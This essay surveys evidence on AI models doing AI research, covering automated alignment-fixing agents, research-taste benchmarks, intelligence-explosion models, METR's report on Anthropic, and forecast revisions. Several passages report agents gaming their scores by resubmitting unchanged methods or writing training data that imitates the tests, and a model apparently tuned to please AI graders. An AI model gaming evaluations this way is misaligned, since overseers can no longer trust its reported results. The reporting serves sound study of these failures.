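Some AI research can also be scored automatically. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and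 posted the result for the other agents to build on.

Each behaviour had three to five tests. A method's score on a test is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so a method that raises a model from 0.4 to 0.7 scores 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is low for a method that works on only one test. With scores of 0.5 and 0.02, the ordinary average is 0.26 but the geometric mean is 0.1. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

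For comparison, 28 researchers averaging 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents cost about $20 an hour to run, so beating the best human proposal cost about $130, not counting the chips. A researcher who used all eight hours cost $1,200.

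Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw its results, while the agents revised theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 methods. If all 150 were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Noise can't explain the whole result, because the top methods also improved results on tests that the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

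The agents did well mainly by refining known methods. In the work on sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on a 2023 paper. A model that graded novelty gave the winning sycophancy method 39 out of 100 and the human proposals 36, so neither was very original. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

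Another experiment came closer to comparing a model with the people who build models. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised Opus's score on an automatic audit of the ten behaviours to 65 percent. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet came close to that score, but it had the advantage of working towards that particular audit.

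The researchers caught agents cheating to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others wrote training data that imitated the tests.

Quick experiments also reduce the need for good judgement. An agent that can test an idea in half an hour can still succeed after 149 bad ones. If each experiment took a week, 150 of them run one after another would take almost three years, so choosing which to run first would matter a great deal. But quick experiments can mislead, as Wen and colleagues found when a method from their agents made no measurable difference in Anthropic's production training.

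### Choosing between proposals

Research taste is the ability to pick promising work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests it with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test keeps only pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

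The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, while other researchers agreed with them on an estimated 77 percent. Guessing would score 60 percent or more about 4 percent of the time, so Fable 5's result was only just distinguishable from chance, and testing many models made a lucky top score more likely. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

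With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too large to rank the models but smaller than the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers. That gap may have a specific cause. On 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 got 69 percent right. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. Such a bias may be easier to correct than a general lack of judgement.

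A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The more basic problem is that *TASTE* treats experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers. A model with better taste than theirs would lose points whenever it disagreed with them, so the test can show that a model is worse than experts but not that it is better.

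A commenter on *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* suggested a fairer test, which would give a model only the papers published before a certain date and ask it how to defeat a known defence against attacks on AI systems. The judges would then compare its proposal with the attack that later worked.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a similar approach. Six models read the literature of four research fields up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers people published in those fields in 2026. The models proposed the same broad tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approach.

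To check whether the AI proposals differed from people's choices because they were original, experts rated proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. They gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, so these seem to have been weaker ideas rather than opportunities that people had missed. The comparison somewhat favours people, because a published paper describes an approach that has already worked well enough to publish. The experts also had to predict whether the AI proposals would succeed, since nobody had carried them out.

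### Does skill carry over to work that nobody can check?

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches a model some skills, such as noticing its own mistakes, that could also help with a business plan or a research proposal. It also teaches skills, such as how to satisfy a test suite, that could be useless or even harmful there.

Carina Hong, the head of Axiom Math, thinks that taste can develop in training. Her company translated the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Hong told Mehta that one of the company's Lean experts first taught the agents a human sense of taste, and that they later picked up more on their own. This is an executive's impression of her own company's product, and it concerns taste in writing Lean, where a computer checks the result.

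*The Tasteful Agent*, a 2026 study, offers more direct evidence. It gave models partly finished long tasks and asked them to choose between two possible next steps. It then compared the results for 11 models with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, where a program checks their bug fixes. If programming skill carried over fully to these choices, the models with higher SWE-bench Verified scores should also have chosen better.

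The models' ability to fix bugs was only loosely related to their ability to make choices. The correlation could be anywhere from 0.04, almost no relationship, to 0.89, a very strong one. For choices about engineering, where one would expect the closest link, the interval runs from −0.30 to 0.79 and so includes no relationship at all. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked 5th at fixing bugs but 10th at making choices, while GPT-5.5 ranked 8th at fixing bugs and 2nd at making choices. Eleven models are too few to show how strong the relationship is, but the two rankings clearly differ.

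Models' writing seems to have improved more than their judgement. In *IdeaTaste*'s blind reviews, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. This gap makes weak ideas harder to spot, because readers often take clear writing as a sign of clear thinking.

Anthropic found a similar mixture when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with teams of scientists, according to a company report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In each of two exercises, at least 13 of the 16 participants thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But the report describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers only superficially related to the problem and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. An expert can filter out such mistakes, so a model like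 this can make a good scientist much faster even though it lacks a good scientist's judgment.

Training a model to pass a check may also have a drawback. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's view, based partly on other users' complaints, but we would expect this behavior from a model that had learned to satisfy graders that measured only part of what people care about.

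## What does the answer change in forecasts of AI progress?

If AI models can become better researchers than the people who build them, forecasts of explosive AI progress become much more plausible. If they can only become cheaper substitutes for those people, progress could still speed up a lot, but a shortage of computing power would probably slow it sooner. In November 2026, forecasters shifted sharply towards predicting faster progress, mainly because of a report on Anthropic that doesn't show which of the two is happening.

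### The research feedback loop

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next generation of models. If models did all of this work, every improvement in the models would also make them better at producing the next one. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare these two effects in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine that AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed, so progress must come from software, which includes training methods, data and the tools around a model. They call it a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating under those conditions.

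Whether it accelerates depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Quality here means how much useful thinking a fixed set of chips can produce. Running twice as many copies of a model counts as one doubling, and so does a gain in ability that is worth as much. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

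$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

This is 1.35 when r is 0.7 and 0.89 when r is 1.2. Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 40 days | 30 days | 27 days |
| Third doubling | 54 days | 30 days | 24 days |
| Fifth doubling | 98 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Total time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) | 4.4 years | 10 months | 6 months |

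Progress slows when r is 0.7, though software still gets 32 times better in the first ten months. When r is 1.2, the doublings speed up so much that the formula gives infinite progress after about nine months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall as software approached its physical limits.

Eth and Davidson estimate r from research people have already done. For image recognition, their central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. After adjusting for other kinds of software progress and for a fixed supply of chips, their range for AI software as a whole is 0.5 to 2. Progress would slow at the low end of that range and accelerate at the high end. They consider an explosion reasonably likely but aren't confident that it will or won't happen.

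### Cheaper researchers or better ones

In their simplest example of an explosion, the number of AI researchers grows but their ability stays the same. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings are even faster. A human-level ceiling on ability would therefore not by itself prevent an explosion.

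In 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that the computing power used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected the number to grow to many millions within a few years. But the first automated researchers might be very inefficient. If a model needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

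A ceiling would still matter, because gains in ability are part of r. Eth and Davidson guess that counting these gains might double r. Without that doubling, their range of 0.5 to 2 would become 0.25 to 1, and progress would slow down at every value in that range except 1. This calculation is rough because the factor of two is a guess, but much of the case for an explosion may depend on models becoming more capable as well as more efficient.

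Extra copies also help less with work that can't be divided. Ten thousand researchers would wait just as long as ten for a two-month training run. If the number of chips is fixed and the number of researchers grows from 1,000 to a million, each has a thousandth as much computation for experiments. Better researchers would ease that shortage by wasting fewer experiments on bad ideas. This makes research taste especially important, but models were well behind experienced researchers when *TASTE* tested it.

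Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly distinguishes two possible effects. Automated research could just speed up progress with today's kind of AI, which might matter less than many in the industry believe, or it could change AI fundamentally.

### What if computation stops growing?

Past software progress might have been much slower if computation had not been growing quickly at the same time, partly because methods such as the Transformer help more in larger models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes an estimate that the efficiency of pretraining rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 at the scales companies were using, doubling about every 7 months. For models trained with a constant 10¹⁸ operations, it rose only an estimated 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

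The research effort was the same in both cases, so on these figures a fixed supply of computation would cut r roughly in half. An r of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, turning an explosion into a slowdown. Eth and Davidson had already made a correction of about this size, lowering their range from 1–4 to 0.5–2. But the correction may be too small, because almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer. Without another discovery of that size, progress at a fixed scale would be far slower.

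The same argument can also support an explosion. If larger training runs make new methods worthwhile, there may be many that nobody has found yet. Researchers with enough chips for runs of 10³² operations could use methods that are worthless at 10²⁷, and past progress would be weak evidence of how many such methods exist. The 21,400-fold and 155-fold figures also cover only pretraining, and nobody has a comparable measurement for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

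Eth and Davidson reply to the objection that computation is scarce by pointing out that more efficient software also reduces the computation that experiments need. Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. This reply is weaker for methods that help mainly at large scale, because a small experiment can make them look hardly worth using.

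Long training runs also slow progress, since each generation of models has to finish training before it can work on the next. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective compute. They expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one.

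Companies will probably keep buying chips. That would make accelerating progress more likely than it is in calculations that assume fixed hardware, whether or not the acceleration counts as a software explosion.

### The report on Anthropic

The best evidence about the loop so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing employees. They found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation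 hadn't caused it.

The estimate depends a lot on how one analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices, and 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check but said publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

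Employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while progress was only about twice as fast. They may have exaggerated in an informal poll, but bottlenecks in experiments and computation could also explain a gap this large. METR, however, found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck over the next year. It also concluded that AI working without people couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

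### Forecasts after the report

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This follows from METR's figures, since 80 percent of an extra 0.9 adds about 0.7 to the normal speed of 1. Using the 1.4 estimate instead would give about 1.3. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

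All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Only three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent. They used several methods:

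| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at its recent rate | late 2027 |
| Employees' reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

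The first three methods assume no further acceleration, so the forecast doesn't require an intelligence explosion. But the methods aren't independent, because they rely heavily on data from one company. The earliest date also depends on a generous view of current models. In the full model's median case, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the results of *TASTE*, though Anthropic's unreleased models may have better taste than the ones *TASTE* tested.

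AI could still become this kind of "superhuman" researcher under a human-level ceiling, since a company might prefer AI that was as good as its best staff but far faster and more numerous. The ceiling would, however, rule out the group's next milestone, AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues give that a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

Other forecasters responded more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation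 gives superintelligence within a year.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. The length of task that models at OpenAI could complete 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* forecast. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same level of detail, so his evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's findings. But it raises the possibility that benchmark scores are rising much faster than models' usefulness in research.

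### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that most were too slow. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated AI the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

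| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
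| AI researchers: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | 2026 |

The last forecast is the median answer from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Not every forecast was too low. Most people correctly expected that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

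Todd's comparison doesn't show that belief in a human-level ceiling caused these misses. Most of the targets were well within human ability. The FrontierMath problems have known answers, so belief in such a ceiling can't explain why anyone expected models to solve only a third of them. Todd also expected a score of 97 percent by 2030, so any ceiling he assumed would have to be at least that high.

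Todd mainly blames two other mistakes. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also didn't fully appreciate that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that rises from 2 to 4 percent is likely to go from 10 to 20 percent in the same time, not from 10 to 12.

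Uncertainty about the trend also misled Ajeya Cotra. In January 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

Mathematics may be an exception. Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027, partly because of an expected gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having "genuinely novel insights". That is the closest any of these forecasters came to assuming a ceiling. The surveyed researchers may have had similar doubts, but a median date doesn't show their reasons.
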